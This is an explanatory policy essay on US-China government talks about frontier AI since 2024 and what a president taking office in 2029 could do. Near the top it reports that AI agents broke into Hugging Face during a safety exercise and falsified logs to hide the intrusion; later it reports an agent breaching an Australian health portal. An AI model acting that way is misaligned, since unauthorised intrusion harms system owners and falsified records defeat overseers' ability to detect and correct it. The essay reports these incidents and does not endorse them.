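# Whether a future US administration could reopen negotiations with China on frontier AI

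## US-China talks on AI since 2024, and what reopening them would mean

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI), and since 2024 their governments have talked, on and off, about its dangers. Officials held one meeting on the subject under President Joe Biden, in Geneva in May 2024, and none in 2025, the first year of Donald Trump's second term. In May 2026 Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed to resume talks, and in September the two governments announced a standing dialogue and a line for warning each other of serious accidents. When Trump's term ends on 20 January 2029, his successor will inherit whatever remains of these arrangements and will have to decide whether to ask China for anything beyond talks.

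The talks are mainly about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, which a small number of companies build. One danger is misuse, such as a criminal gang using such a system to attack a bank or a power grid. Another is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. Something roughly like this happened in the summer of 2026. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, citing a Reuters report, said that nearly 700 AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a safety exercise. The agents, which ran on models from the US company OpenAI, then falsified logs that would have shown the intrusion.

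US export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips, chipmaking tools and related services to China, complicate every US-China discussion of AI. Developers need very large numbers of advanced chips to train frontier systems, so the controls directly affect how fast Chinese companies can advance. Chinese officials want the controls eased, but American officials have generally refused to discuss them as part of talks on safety.

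News reports use "talks", "deal" and "agreement" loosely, but the differences matter here. In a dialogue, officials exchange views without bargaining. An incident channel, which is narrower, is an agreed line for one government to warn the other of a serious event involving AI. It does not oblige either government to change how its companies build the technology. In a negotiation, each side offers commitments in return for the other's. A successful negotiation produces an agreement, though leaders sometimes reach one with little bargaining by jointly declaring something both already believed. An agreement may be legally binding, or it may be a political commitment, which is a promise between governments with no legal force. So far the United States and China have set up arrangements for talking and made a few political commitments, but they have not negotiated limits on frontier AI.

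### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The Geneva meeting grew out of a summit at Woodside, California, in November 2023, where Biden and Xi agreed that their governments should discuss the risks of AI. Officials met for one day, 14 May 2024. The Americans sent specialists in technology and national security. Tarun Chhabra ran technology policy at the National Security Council, the president's foreign policy staff, and Seth Center was the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology. Yang Tao, who led the Chinese delegation, managed relations with the United States as head of the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, but he brought officials from the ministries responsible for science, industry and economic planning.

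The American delegation wanted a technical exchange on how each government assessed and managed the risks of advanced systems, and told reporters beforehand that US technology restrictions were not up for negotiation. The Chinese delegation wanted to discuss those restrictions and to press for the United Nations as the main forum for global AI rules. In separate statements afterwards, both governments called the discussion constructive, and the White House also called it candid. The White House said the US had raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China, while the Chinese foreign ministry said China had sternly objected to US restrictions on its AI sector.

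The day produced no other public results. *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, a retrospective in the technology policy newsletter Geopolitechs, likened it to "setting up the table" and listed no substantive agreement or concrete cooperation. The governments later agreed in principle to a second round, but it never took place.

The only substantive result of the Biden period came on 16 November 2024, when Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, alongside the annual summit of APEC, the Asia-Pacific economic forum. They affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting, but they issued no joint text, did not define human control and made no provision for either side to check on the other.

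Advocates of a wider agreement often cite the Lima statement as a precedent, so it matters how much bargaining lay behind it. The United States had already adopted human control as its own nuclear policy in 2022. According to the Brookings analysis *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, neither government made its restraint depend on the other's. Each thought the restraint sensible on its own account, and their officials negotiated only when and in what setting to announce it. On that reading, the statement is evidence that the two governments can state a shared interest, but much weaker evidence that they could trade one limit for another.

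### The lapse of 2025 and the Beijing summit

Biden left office two months after Lima, and the talks lapsed. Trade dominated the relationship in 2025, as Trump escalated a tariff war and China restricted its exports of rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics. On 21 July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the planned meeting as the first US-China dialogue on AI under the Trump administration.

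Interest in talks revived in the spring of 2026, amid alarm over Claude Mythos, a model from the US company Anthropic that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. A Chinese article summarised by the newsletter aisafetychina cited Mythos as a sign of how quickly general-purpose AI was advancing. The article warned that loss of control could cause nuclear, biological, financial and social harm, and argued that only China and the United States had the resources and standing to lead a response. An earlier Geopolitechs headline asked whether Mythos was restarting the dialogue. The timing is consistent with this, but the Chinese government's statement on the new talks did not name any model.

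Trump visited Beijing in mid-May. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was the first to mention an AI dialogue publicly, and Beijing confirmed it on 19 May. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun told reporters that the two leaders had "agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on artificial intelligence", as quoted by Malay Mail (2026). The official English report, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), describes an agreement to "hold dialogue between the two governments". At this stage, officials on both sides had announced that they intended to talk but had published no agenda.

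Guo spoke of promoting the development of AI as well as improving its governance, for the benefit of the whole international community. But the shared worry that brought the governments together was narrower. The South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) identified it as misuse by terrorists and criminal gangs. Bessent had suggested that talks could begin within four to eight weeks, but they took about four months to start.

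### New York and Washington, September 2026

The first conversation was part of a trade negotiation. On 20 September, in New York, Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice-Premier He Lifeng, China's lead on economic matters. The official Chinese report, Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), mostly covers economic and trade issues and the implementation of what earlier talks had settled, with one sentence saying that the teams also discussed AI. According to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), Bessent used the weekend to work on the incident channel.

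Economic officials now led both delegations, which ended the mismatch seen in Geneva. They were also close enough to their presidents to reach agreements. But neither Bessent nor He is an AI specialist, and they were now discussing AI alongside tariffs.

Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September. The White House published the results in its *Fact Sheet* (2026) late on 25 September, and the Chinese side published a list of eight points the next day. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American wording on AI. The Chinese wording is item seven in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the same passage from the website of the State Council, China's cabinet.

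| | White House | State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

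The two governments' texts match almost word for word, which suggests that officials drafted them together. Both refer to a "next" exchange, so the governments seem to count the September conversations as the first. Both describe a dialogue for exchanging views, and neither mentions limits, standards or inspections.

The two sides use different names for the technology. Trump dislikes the word "artificial", which he says makes the technology sound fake, and his administration now calls it "super intelligence". The White House announced that the two leaders had agreed to use the new term, but the Chinese list keeps "AI" throughout. NDTV's *$30-Billion Tariff Cut, AI Dialogue* reports that the Chinese foreign ministry, in a separate statement, said only that it "valued" Washington's use of the term. The disagreement is harmless in itself, but it is a small example of the American side announcing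 a common position that the Chinese side did not adopt in its own text.

The leaders were further apart on substance than the documents suggest. Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", and that this was China's position too. Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents* reports that Xi spoke of a joint responsibility to keep AI under human control. After Xi left, Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". He put the American lead over China at a year or more, and said that a leader in a race does not open its work to the other side. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, which carries these remarks, also reports a plan for a memorandum on crisis communication between the two armed forces. This plan is separate from the channel for AI incidents, though the two might overlap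 if an AI system caused a military emergency.

### What the incident channel would have to do

The September texts each describe the channel in one sentence. Berkowitz pointed out that they don't specify which incidents would call for its use or what each side would tell the other. The channel does not yet have the equipment, staff and clear purpose of the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow, to which some commentators compared it.

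VOA asked several American specialists how a working version might look. Paul Triolo, who advises companies on Chinese technology policy at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, thought a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to computer systems in either country. Hugging Face is one recent example, and Australia has reported another, in which an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the governments to concentrate on incidents that cause grave physical damage or large financial losses, such as a hospital forced to close by a cyberattack that an AI system carried out by accident. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI, and said both leaders should be told quickly about any incident involving nuclear command systems.

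According to Triolo, each government would first need domestic rules requiring its major AI companies to report serious incidents, because it cannot pass on a warning it has never received. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and probably assign technical staff to the job. Secrecy is a further difficulty, because a useful warning may reveal what a company's most advanced system can do or how a government found out about the incident. Triolo thought the channel could remain useful in periods of high tension, but that its durability would depend on how the two sides protected sensitive information.

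### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

On 10 November, Bessent gave the fullest American description of the dialogue so far, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. According to the Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstanding between the two systems, and that the coming meeting in Shenzhen would advance it. He also expected the governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. That goes further than the September texts, because comparing test methods is practical work that could one day support common standards. But he was describing only what he expected, and he warned his audience to have "no illusions" about the differences between the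 countries. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes him as saying that the work had begun "at President Trump's direction".

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, alongside the APEC summit. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had reached an understanding on military AI. He counted it among the trip's main achievements, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne.

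The public evidence for the understanding is thin. It rests on Bessent's account, and VOA later reported that no written statement released after the talks included it. According to Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. The quoted passage is consistent with what Bessent described, but it concerns AI in general and does not mention military decisions.

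The scope is also unclear. Bessent first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, but later in the same interview he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A drone that selects and strikes a single target on its own would break the first rule but might well comply with the second. Military planners would need to know which rule their leaders meant. The Lima statement on nuclear weapons covered far less, but it dealt with one identifiable decision, and both governments had written it down.

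Trump's own description was looser. He spoke of "joint guardrails" at a press conference and told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not at the price of "trillions of dollars of value" (Frudd, *Bessent*, Epoch Times, 2026). This was warmer than his language in September, but he attached no text to it, and he repeated his opposition to global regulation of AI at the same APEC summit. His Commerce Department also tightened restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips in the week of the meeting.

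It is uncertain whether the SI Dialogue held its November round. VOA had expected the session around or during the APEC summit, but the reports on Shenzhen from Reuters, VOA and the Epoch Times mention no separate session, name no delegates and do not say whether the incident channel is working. The governments may regard the leaders' own conversation as the promised exchange, since The Korea Times had read the September fact sheet as referring to the Trump-Xi meeting itself. If so, the specialists who would have to define an incident and agree on a threshold may not yet have met in the new format. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where tariffs are the main unresolved issue.

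### Two meanings of "reopening"

As of early December 2026, talks between the US and China on AI are still open. The two governments have agreed to a dialogue, at least on paper, and their presidents have discussed AI at three meetings in seven months. For a president who takes office in January 2029, reopening talks could therefore mean reviving the dialogue, if it has lapsed by then, or widening it into a negotiation over limits on the most capable systems.

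The current dialogue could well lapse, as the Geneva dialogue did after a change of president. Nothing in the September texts makes it more durable. It has no treaty or permanent office behind it, and much of the public activity on the American side has run through one cabinet member. But reviving it would be fairly easy. In both cases so far, a meeting of the two leaders was enough to start the process, and officials met about six months after Woodside and about four months after Beijing. Neither president needed a vote in Congress, and neither government had to give anything up. If Beijing is willing, a new president could probably restore a dialogue within the first year.

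Extending US-China talks to limits on frontier AI would be a different undertaking. These limits could include a cap on the computing power used to train a system, a requirement to pass safety tests before release, or a halt to certain kinds of research. Each would stop somebody from doing something profitable or militarily useful. The two governments would have to define what the limit covers and decide what each receives in return. Each would also need a way to check that the other complied, and some reason to think the promise would last.

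None of the US-China talks since 2024 sets a precedent for negotiating a limit on frontier systems. In Geneva, officials compared approaches. In Lima, if the Brookings analysis is right, each side announced a restraint that it would have observed anyway. Bessent similarly described the Shenzhen understanding as having "nothing to do with competition", whereas a limit on frontier systems would directly affect competition. Even the agenda for such a negotiation is unsettled. The Brookings analysis lists questions that the governments need to address just to put the present dialogue on a sound course: who should take part, how to treat models that developers publish for anyone to run, whether China should have access to American models, and how the talks relate to chip controls.

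Specialists disagree about how far the existing talks could lead. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September results may already be close to the most the relationship allows. He thought the United States was ahead but China was close enough to believe it could catch up, so both had reasons to keep competing. He still saw value in dialogue for building confidence and a common understanding of the risks. Sisson expected no breakthrough in November but thought even a modest agreement could become a foundation for later cooperation.

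Their positions are partly compatible. A dialogue still running in 2029 would give the next president officials who know their counterparts, perhaps a shared definition of a serious incident, and some experience of how candid the other side is willing to be. A negotiation would need all of these, but each government would also need a reason to accept a limit it would not have chosen alone, and neither has yet had to find such a reason.

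## The case for seeking an agreement before 2029

Some American politicians and researchers think the events of 2026 have already given both governments a reason to seek an agreement, and that waiting for the president who takes office in January 2029 would be reckless. They disagree about what Trump could usefully do before then. Senator Bernie Sanders and a few conservative writers want a treaty now, while several Washington think tanks want smaller arrangements that a later president could build on.

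### A treaty now

Sanders, an independent from Vermont, has pressed the case hardest. Shortly before the Beijing summit, his office published *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders). In it, he urged the two leaders to let top scientists share technical information and agree on red lines for dangerous behaviour, to make sure that models are safe, and to move towards a treaty banning superintelligence, by which he meant an artificial mind smarter than any human and able to act beyond human control. By September, Sanders (2026) was calling on Trump to negotiate a "comprehensive treaty" with Xi that would also pause the development of advanced AI.

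Sanders has drafted a domestic counterpart with Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders' office, the bill would permanently ban superintelligence and halt advanced AI development until a new federal agency set safety rules. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. The bill would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements and using tools such as export controls to stop anyone in the world from building superintelligence. Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reported that Sanders unveiled it on 23 September, the first day of Xi's visit to Washington. Sanders intends to revive it when the new Congress meets in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

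The bill sets a lower threshold than the May statement did. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines superintelligence as a system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that developers could easily modify to do so. The definition also covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A Chinese negotiator could fairly ask whether the best American models already meet the first part of this definition. Even companies that favour slowing down would object to making the ban permanent. TechRadar noted that OpenAI has talked of gradually raising the limit on capability as safety techniques improve.

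Sanders's model is the nuclear arms agreement between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev, which the progressive news site Common Dreams identified as their 1987 treaty. The comparison works well in that Reagan, a committed opponent of the Soviet Union, signed because he thought the agreement served American interests. It works less well in that the treaty eliminated missiles that both armed forces had already built and could count, whereas a pause on AI would restrain private companies from building something that does not yet exist. Formal talks on those missiles also took six years, starting in 1981, and the Soviets walked out at one point. That history is a good argument for starting early, but it gives little reason to expect a signature before 2029.

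Conservatives have made a similar argument in language closer to Trump's own. The Washington Examiner's *Tech insiders are building bunkers*, an opinion piece published before Xi's September visit, invoked Trump's book *The Art of the Deal* and urged him to secure a strong agreement with Xi. It blamed "reckless competition" for raising the chance that people lose control of AI. Patrick Dugan, an independent AI researcher writing for the Daily Caller News Foundation, proposed a "Big Beautiful Treaty" that would cover Taiwan's exports, a joint task force against rogue AI, and safety pledges for research on systems that improve themselves. Jeremie Harris, an AI policy analyst known as a China hawk, said in July that a treaty was starting to look like it would have to be "on the table", according to NonZero's *The coming US-China rapprochement*. These are only a few commentators, but they suggest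 that the idea is not confined to the left.

The most developed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Its draft treaty text would postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades, until developers know how to make it safe. Some leading experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10 percent, and the paper treats even that as a risk governments must address.

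All these proposals assume that the danger is shared, that it is near, and that neither country can remove it alone. If all three assumptions are true, waiting more than two years for a more willing president could be a serious mistake. But the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

There is good evidence that the physical danger is shared. Criminals can misuse a capable model wherever its developer is based, and an American company's agent has breached Australia's health system. It is less clear that Beijing sees loss of control as a problem both countries should solve by slowing down. Kendra Schaefer, who follows technology policy at the consultancy Trivium, argued in the Trivium China Podcast episode *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* that China takes the risks seriously but rejects the idea that its own progress is the problem.

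To argue that the danger is near, Sanders listed recent troubles in a Senate speech on 2 December. According to Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'*, he cited disruptions to air travel and banking, and the British prime minister's statement that there had been more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Such attacks show that present systems can already do damage, but not that superintelligence will arrive before 2029. A letter from more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies is more relevant to timing. They warned of a real risk that AI development will accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the letter.

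Many opponents of a pause accept the third assumption. On 8 September Bessent said, "We can't pause", arguing that the Chinese would not. Taken at face value, this is an objection to a unilateral pause, and a Chinese commitment to pause would answer it. Trump's objection is more fundamental. He said in September that "whoever wins AI, wins", which treats the technology as a prize for one country and leaves little room for the idea that it endangers both. Chang Jun Yan, a specialist in military studies at Singapore's S Rajaratnam School, told the BBC that a deal was "next to impossible" because each government treats AI as a core security interest.

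Sanders's own plan also conflicts somewhat with the third assumption, because his bill would start an American pause without waiting for China. The bill might still help. Before the September talks, China's state broadcaster demanded in a post that Washington first prove its rules bind its own companies, and a domestic law would be a strong reply. But American negotiators would already have given up much of what they could offer in return for Chinese restraint.

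### Smaller steps that a later president could use

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, defended direct engagement "even if it is quite modest at first". Several think tanks have since tried to work out what modest engagement should include, starting from what Trump and Xi might accept.

The most ambitious of these proposals comes from the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party. Published before the September talks, Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the two governments to discuss loss of control directly, along with ways of "pacing", or moderating the speed of AI development. It suggested that American officials open with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face intrusion and take questions from the Chinese side. It then listed five results to aim for:

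- an emergency line between the governments
- an agreed definition of a "genuine security threat" from frontier AI, as distinct from commercial competition
- a working group on pacing, with a date for its next meeting
- a joint declaration that research on keeping AI under control should be public
- a statement by both presidents on loss of control

In September the governments took up the procedural items on this list, with an incident channel and a month for their next exchange, but not the substantive ones.

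The proposal to publish research on controlling AI is unusual because it could work even if China didn't reciprocate. If American laboratories published their best methods and Chinese ones published nothing, Chinese developers could still build the American methods into their open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download). The Center for American Progress argued that this would make Americans safer too. It limited the proposal to control methods because it thinks US companies are right to guard their other technology against Chinese copying.

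Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander, who wrote the Brookings analysis, would ask for less. They want specialists from both governments to meet often and compare how they test for a short list of dangers, including cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and faulty output that could wreck critical infrastructure. They think neither side should adopt a safety measure in return for anything. They criticise McGuire for seeking constraints on each country's AI development, and even Triolo for hoping the talks could define red lines.

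The Geneva talks, where the Chinese delegation wanted to discuss chips, show the reason for this caution. Once a safety test becomes a concession, a government has a reason to withhold it until the other side offers something in return. MacCarthy and Schonander allow that red lines and restrictions on releasing models might eventually enter the dialogue, after a gradual process has restored some trust, but they say the parties should not aim for a binding treaty or even shared norms. Their position therefore offers only limited support to a president who wants the dialogue to grow into a negotiation.

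Two researchers at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace hold a similar position but say more about what the exchange would achieve. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, calls his approach "AI safety in parallel". Each government would reduce risks at home for its own security, whatever the other did, and officials would meet to improve each other's methods. A technique that made a model 25 percent safer and only 2 percent more capable, for example, would probably be worth sharing even with an adversary. He does not expect officials to trust one another, but he thinks a long conversation tends to reveal whether the other side has really thought about a risk, which helps predict what it will do.

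In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, his colleague Singer (2026) proposes starting with testing for extreme risks. Officials could compare how they organise red teams, groups that deliberately try to make a model misbehave, without revealing the prompts they use to extract sensitive data. Singer thought the prospects were better than in 2024 because Shanghai AI Lab had since developed its own tests for extreme risks. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the lab's results resembled his company's. Both Carnegie researchers reject any exchange of chips for safety promises, and Sheehan would end the talks if Chinese officials wanted only that.

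The Institute for Security and Technology, a US non-profit, puts most weight on holding talks regularly. After a September summit produced no formal AI agreement, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argued in *Before the first AI crisis* that the US and China need a habit of talking before a crisis comes. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren suggest modelling this on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two countries' armed forces discuss safety at sea. They find that US-China dialogues last when meetings are regular, the subject stays narrow and both governments get something useful from attending.

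### How small steps might lead to larger ones

Suppose the next president wants both countries to test frontier models for the ability to escape human control before anyone releases them. If the present dialogue has achieved nothing by then, American negotiators would first have to find out which Chinese officials have authority over the matter. They would also have to agree with those officials on what counts as escaping control, and guess whether Beijing would keep its word. Each task would take time and expose the president to accusations of naivety. The case for small steps is that officials can do much of this work earlier, when less is at stake.

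Shared vocabulary may be the most useful part of an agreement. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab notes that "loss of control" has many definitions in China. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reports that Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants an agreed meaning for "meaningful human control", so that the two governments cannot use the same words to justify different degrees of machine autonomy. Bessent described the Shenzhen understanding on military AI in two incompatible ways, which shows why agreed definitions matter. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student prize essay, offers civil aviation as a precedent, because technicians there agreed on how to measure safety before governments agreed on what to do about the measurements.

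A record of kept promises would take longer to build. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety* describes a working group that starts by sharing information that carries little risk and "ratchets up" to technical and political cooperation. Each warning that proves accurate would make the next, more sensitive one easier to send and to believe. A later president could point to this record when asking Congress or the intelligence agencies to accept a larger commitment.

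Opponents of limits also believe that talks can lead to treaties. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* supports talking but advises the government not to sign anything. It warns that the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited battleships in 1922, and the later convention banning biological weapons both began with conversations like these. The two examples show that such an outcome is possible but not that it is likely, because R Street left out all the talks that didn't produce a treaty.

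The Cold War hotline is ambiguous evidence too. According to an article in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, Soviet diplomats in Washington had depended on a telegraph messenger during the Cuban missile crisis. The two governments agreed on a direct link in June 1963, and their leaders used it during the Six-Day War and other crises. A treaty banning most nuclear tests followed in August 1963. But the missile crisis had frightened both governments into wanting both agreements, so the order of events does not show that the hotline made the treaty easier to reach.

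China Books Review's *Before parity* offers a rival explanation of what makes serious bargaining possible. It argues from the Soviet case that a credible conversation about controlling AI must wait until China has capabilities comparable to America's. If this is right, officials could meet every month until 2029 without making a limit any easier to negotiate, unless China caught up in the meantime. The essay still favours practical steps now, such as giving others time to strengthen their defences whenever a new model crosses an agreed capability threshold.

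Any of three outcomes by January 2029 would count against the theory: the governments have held two years of meetings without defining a serious incident, they have kept silent about an accident that plainly called for a warning, or they have made no promise that changed what any company did. All three together would be hard to explain away. The maritime talks are a discouraging precedent. They began in 1998 and have never led to limits on either navy, and Beijing cancelled them in 2022 in protest at a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House. Like the present dialogue, they were never meant to produce limits.

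The proposals from the Center for American Progress, Brookings and Carnegie set no deadline for talks to produce a commitment. One objection is that meetings could continue for years while the danger grew. Sheehan concedes that his approach "might well prove insufficient" and says the governments would then have to adapt quickly. Anyone who believes the danger is near will doubt that the governments would have time to adapt.

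### What a reluctant president would sign

Another difficulty is that Trump opposes limits and may agree only to measures that require him to give up nothing. According to Associated Press' *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China, Bessent Says* (2026), his administration proposed the incident channel while he was resisting calls to slow development, arguing that a slowdown would help China catch up. Reuters reported that the administration had also suggested asking AI companies in both countries to "police themselves". A series of such agreements might leave the next president with a record of kept promises that neither government had been tempted to break. Beijing would learn little from that record about whether Washington would honour a limit that cost American companies money.

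This objection is even more damaging to the proposal for an immediate treaty, because if Trump won't accept a small sacrifice, he won't accept a pause. It also weakens the argument for small steps, but only to the extent that their value depends on what they lead to.

A working incident channel would be worth having even if it led to nothing else. Zilan Qian, quoted in Channel 4 News' *Comparing 2026 AI race to 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis* (2026), asks what would happen if an American AI agent hacked a Chinese website, or the reverse. Each government would need a way to convince the other that nobody had ordered it. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University said in the same programme that lower trust between the two countries increases the danger, because neither would know whether a model had malfunctioned or someone had acted deliberately. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual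 Distrust* (2026), Xiao argues for practical cooperation alongside competition. If an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, leaders might have only minutes to decide whether they were under attack.

A government that uses the channel to report an accident has to admit that one of its companies lost control of a system. If Washington or Beijing sent such a warning promptly and it proved accurate, the other side would have evidence of good faith that easily made promises cannot provide.

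For now, detection may be a bigger obstacle than diplomacy. The breach in Australia happened in June, but OpenAI discovered it only in August and told the Australian government in September. A direct line between Washington and Beijing would have made no difference in the first two months. Trump could impose the reporting rules that Triolo called for, and require companies to watch for such breaches, without accepting any limit on how capable American AI becomes.

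If the two governments will not engage seriously, the Center for American Progress wants other countries, companies and civil society to keep the dialogue going for "a better negotiating environment". Such contacts cannot bind anyone, but they can continue after a change of government. Jiang and Sisson both belong to a dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and Tsinghua have run since 2019, through two changes of US president.

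## The case for more pressure first, and the case against any agreement

Americans who oppose an AI deal with China usually want tighter export controls as well, but they disagree about whether the United States should ever sign one. Some think the two countries will eventually need an agreement on frontier AI, and want the United States to widen its lead before it bargains. Others think no agreement would be worth signing, however large the lead. If Chinese companies fell two years behind, the first group would open negotiations, while the second would keep trying to widen the gap.

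### Widening the lead before bargaining

Chris McGuire, who thought the September results might be close to the most the relationship allows, has made the fullest case for pressure first. He led US-China AI policy at the National Security Council under Biden and was previously the State Department's lead expert on arms control with Russia. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written just before the Beijing summit, he accepts much of what advocates of an agreement say. He agrees that both countries would suffer if a terrorist group used an AI model to develop a biological weapon, and he thinks preventing this will require cooperation in the long run. He only doubts that Beijing would negotiate in good faith now.

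McGuire argues that Chinese leaders think their companies can catch up with American ones, which he estimated in May were about eight months ahead. As long as they think so, in his view, they have no reason to accept a limit that would slow China down, and they will treat safety talks mainly as a way to get American technology. He points to the Geneva meeting, where the Chinese delegation pressed its complaints about chips, and to China's attitude to arms control in general. Chinese military strategists have called arms control a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages. Chinese leaders also have not lived through anything like the Cuban missile crisis, which in his account gave American and Soviet negotiators a personal sense of what failure could mean.

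Beijing's confidence has probably grown since then. In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the company said performed about as well as the best American ones. McGuire, interviewed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), said K3 was probably the most capable Chinese model.

McGuire sees three ways to change Beijing's calculation. Washington could loosen its export controls and hope that a stronger China would keep its promises. It could wait for an AI disaster frightening enough to change minds in Beijing. Or it could apply "maximum pressure" by closing the gaps in the controls, which he considers the only responsible choice. Chinese companies can still buy some American chips, rent others through cloud services, smuggle them through third countries, or use American chipmaking tools to produce their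 own. McGuire estimated that China would produce only about 2 percent as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026, so he expects a real shortage if those routes close. He thinks the American lead could then grow to 18 to 24 months, though he doesn't show how he reached that figure.

A Chinese government that saw a wide and growing gap with American AI might accept limits on its own companies in return for even modest limits on American ones. McGuire also thinks it would be more likely to comply, for fear that superior American AI could detect cheating and help Washington retaliate.

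While Xi was in Washington, McGuire added a historical argument in the Council on Foreign Relations' *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China*. He reviewed the main nuclear treaties and found that the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) had signed nearly all of them when they were roughly equal. The 1991 START treaty and its 2010 successor set the same limits for both sides. The clearest exception is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which Sanders cites as a model for acting at once. The Soviets destroyed 1,846 missiles under it and the Americans 846, and it did not limit sea-launched and air-launched missiles, in which the United States was ahead. McGuire argues that Mikhail Gorbachev accepted these terms because he had concluded that his country could not afford to keep racing. McGuire found no case in which the weaker side accepted limits on a critical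 technology while it still thought it could win. If Beijing reached Gorbachev's conclusion, an AI agreement could constrain China more than the United States.

### Why this argument points to a later president

McGuire names no date for a negotiation, saying only that Trump should create the conditions for one "down the road". For those conditions to exist, Washington would have to close the gaps in its controls, the shortage would have to hold Chinese models back, and Beijing would have to decide that it could not recover. All of this could hardly happen before January 2029, even if the campaign began now.

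The campaign of maximum pressure that McGuire favours has barely begun. On 19 November, Reuters reported a House committee's statement that the United States had approved sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China in six months. Other headlines that week concerned smuggling of chips made by Nvidia, the leading American supplier. The administration has taken some steps in McGuire's direction. It has since blacklisted Megaspeed, a company at the centre of the smuggling scandal, and the Commerce Department tightened some restrictions in the week of the Shenzhen meeting.

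The next president's position therefore depends heavily on what Trump does in his last two years. If he tightens the controls soon, his successor might inherit a China that is ready to bargain. If he keeps approving large sales, his successor would have to start applying pressure in 2029 and might not be able to negotiate on McGuire's terms until the 2030s. In *The Coming AI Backlash*, McGuire expects AI to be the most important issue in the 2028 election, and wants the government to test models for safety before release as well as extend the American lead. A president with both the lead and a testing rule could at least ask China to match the rule.

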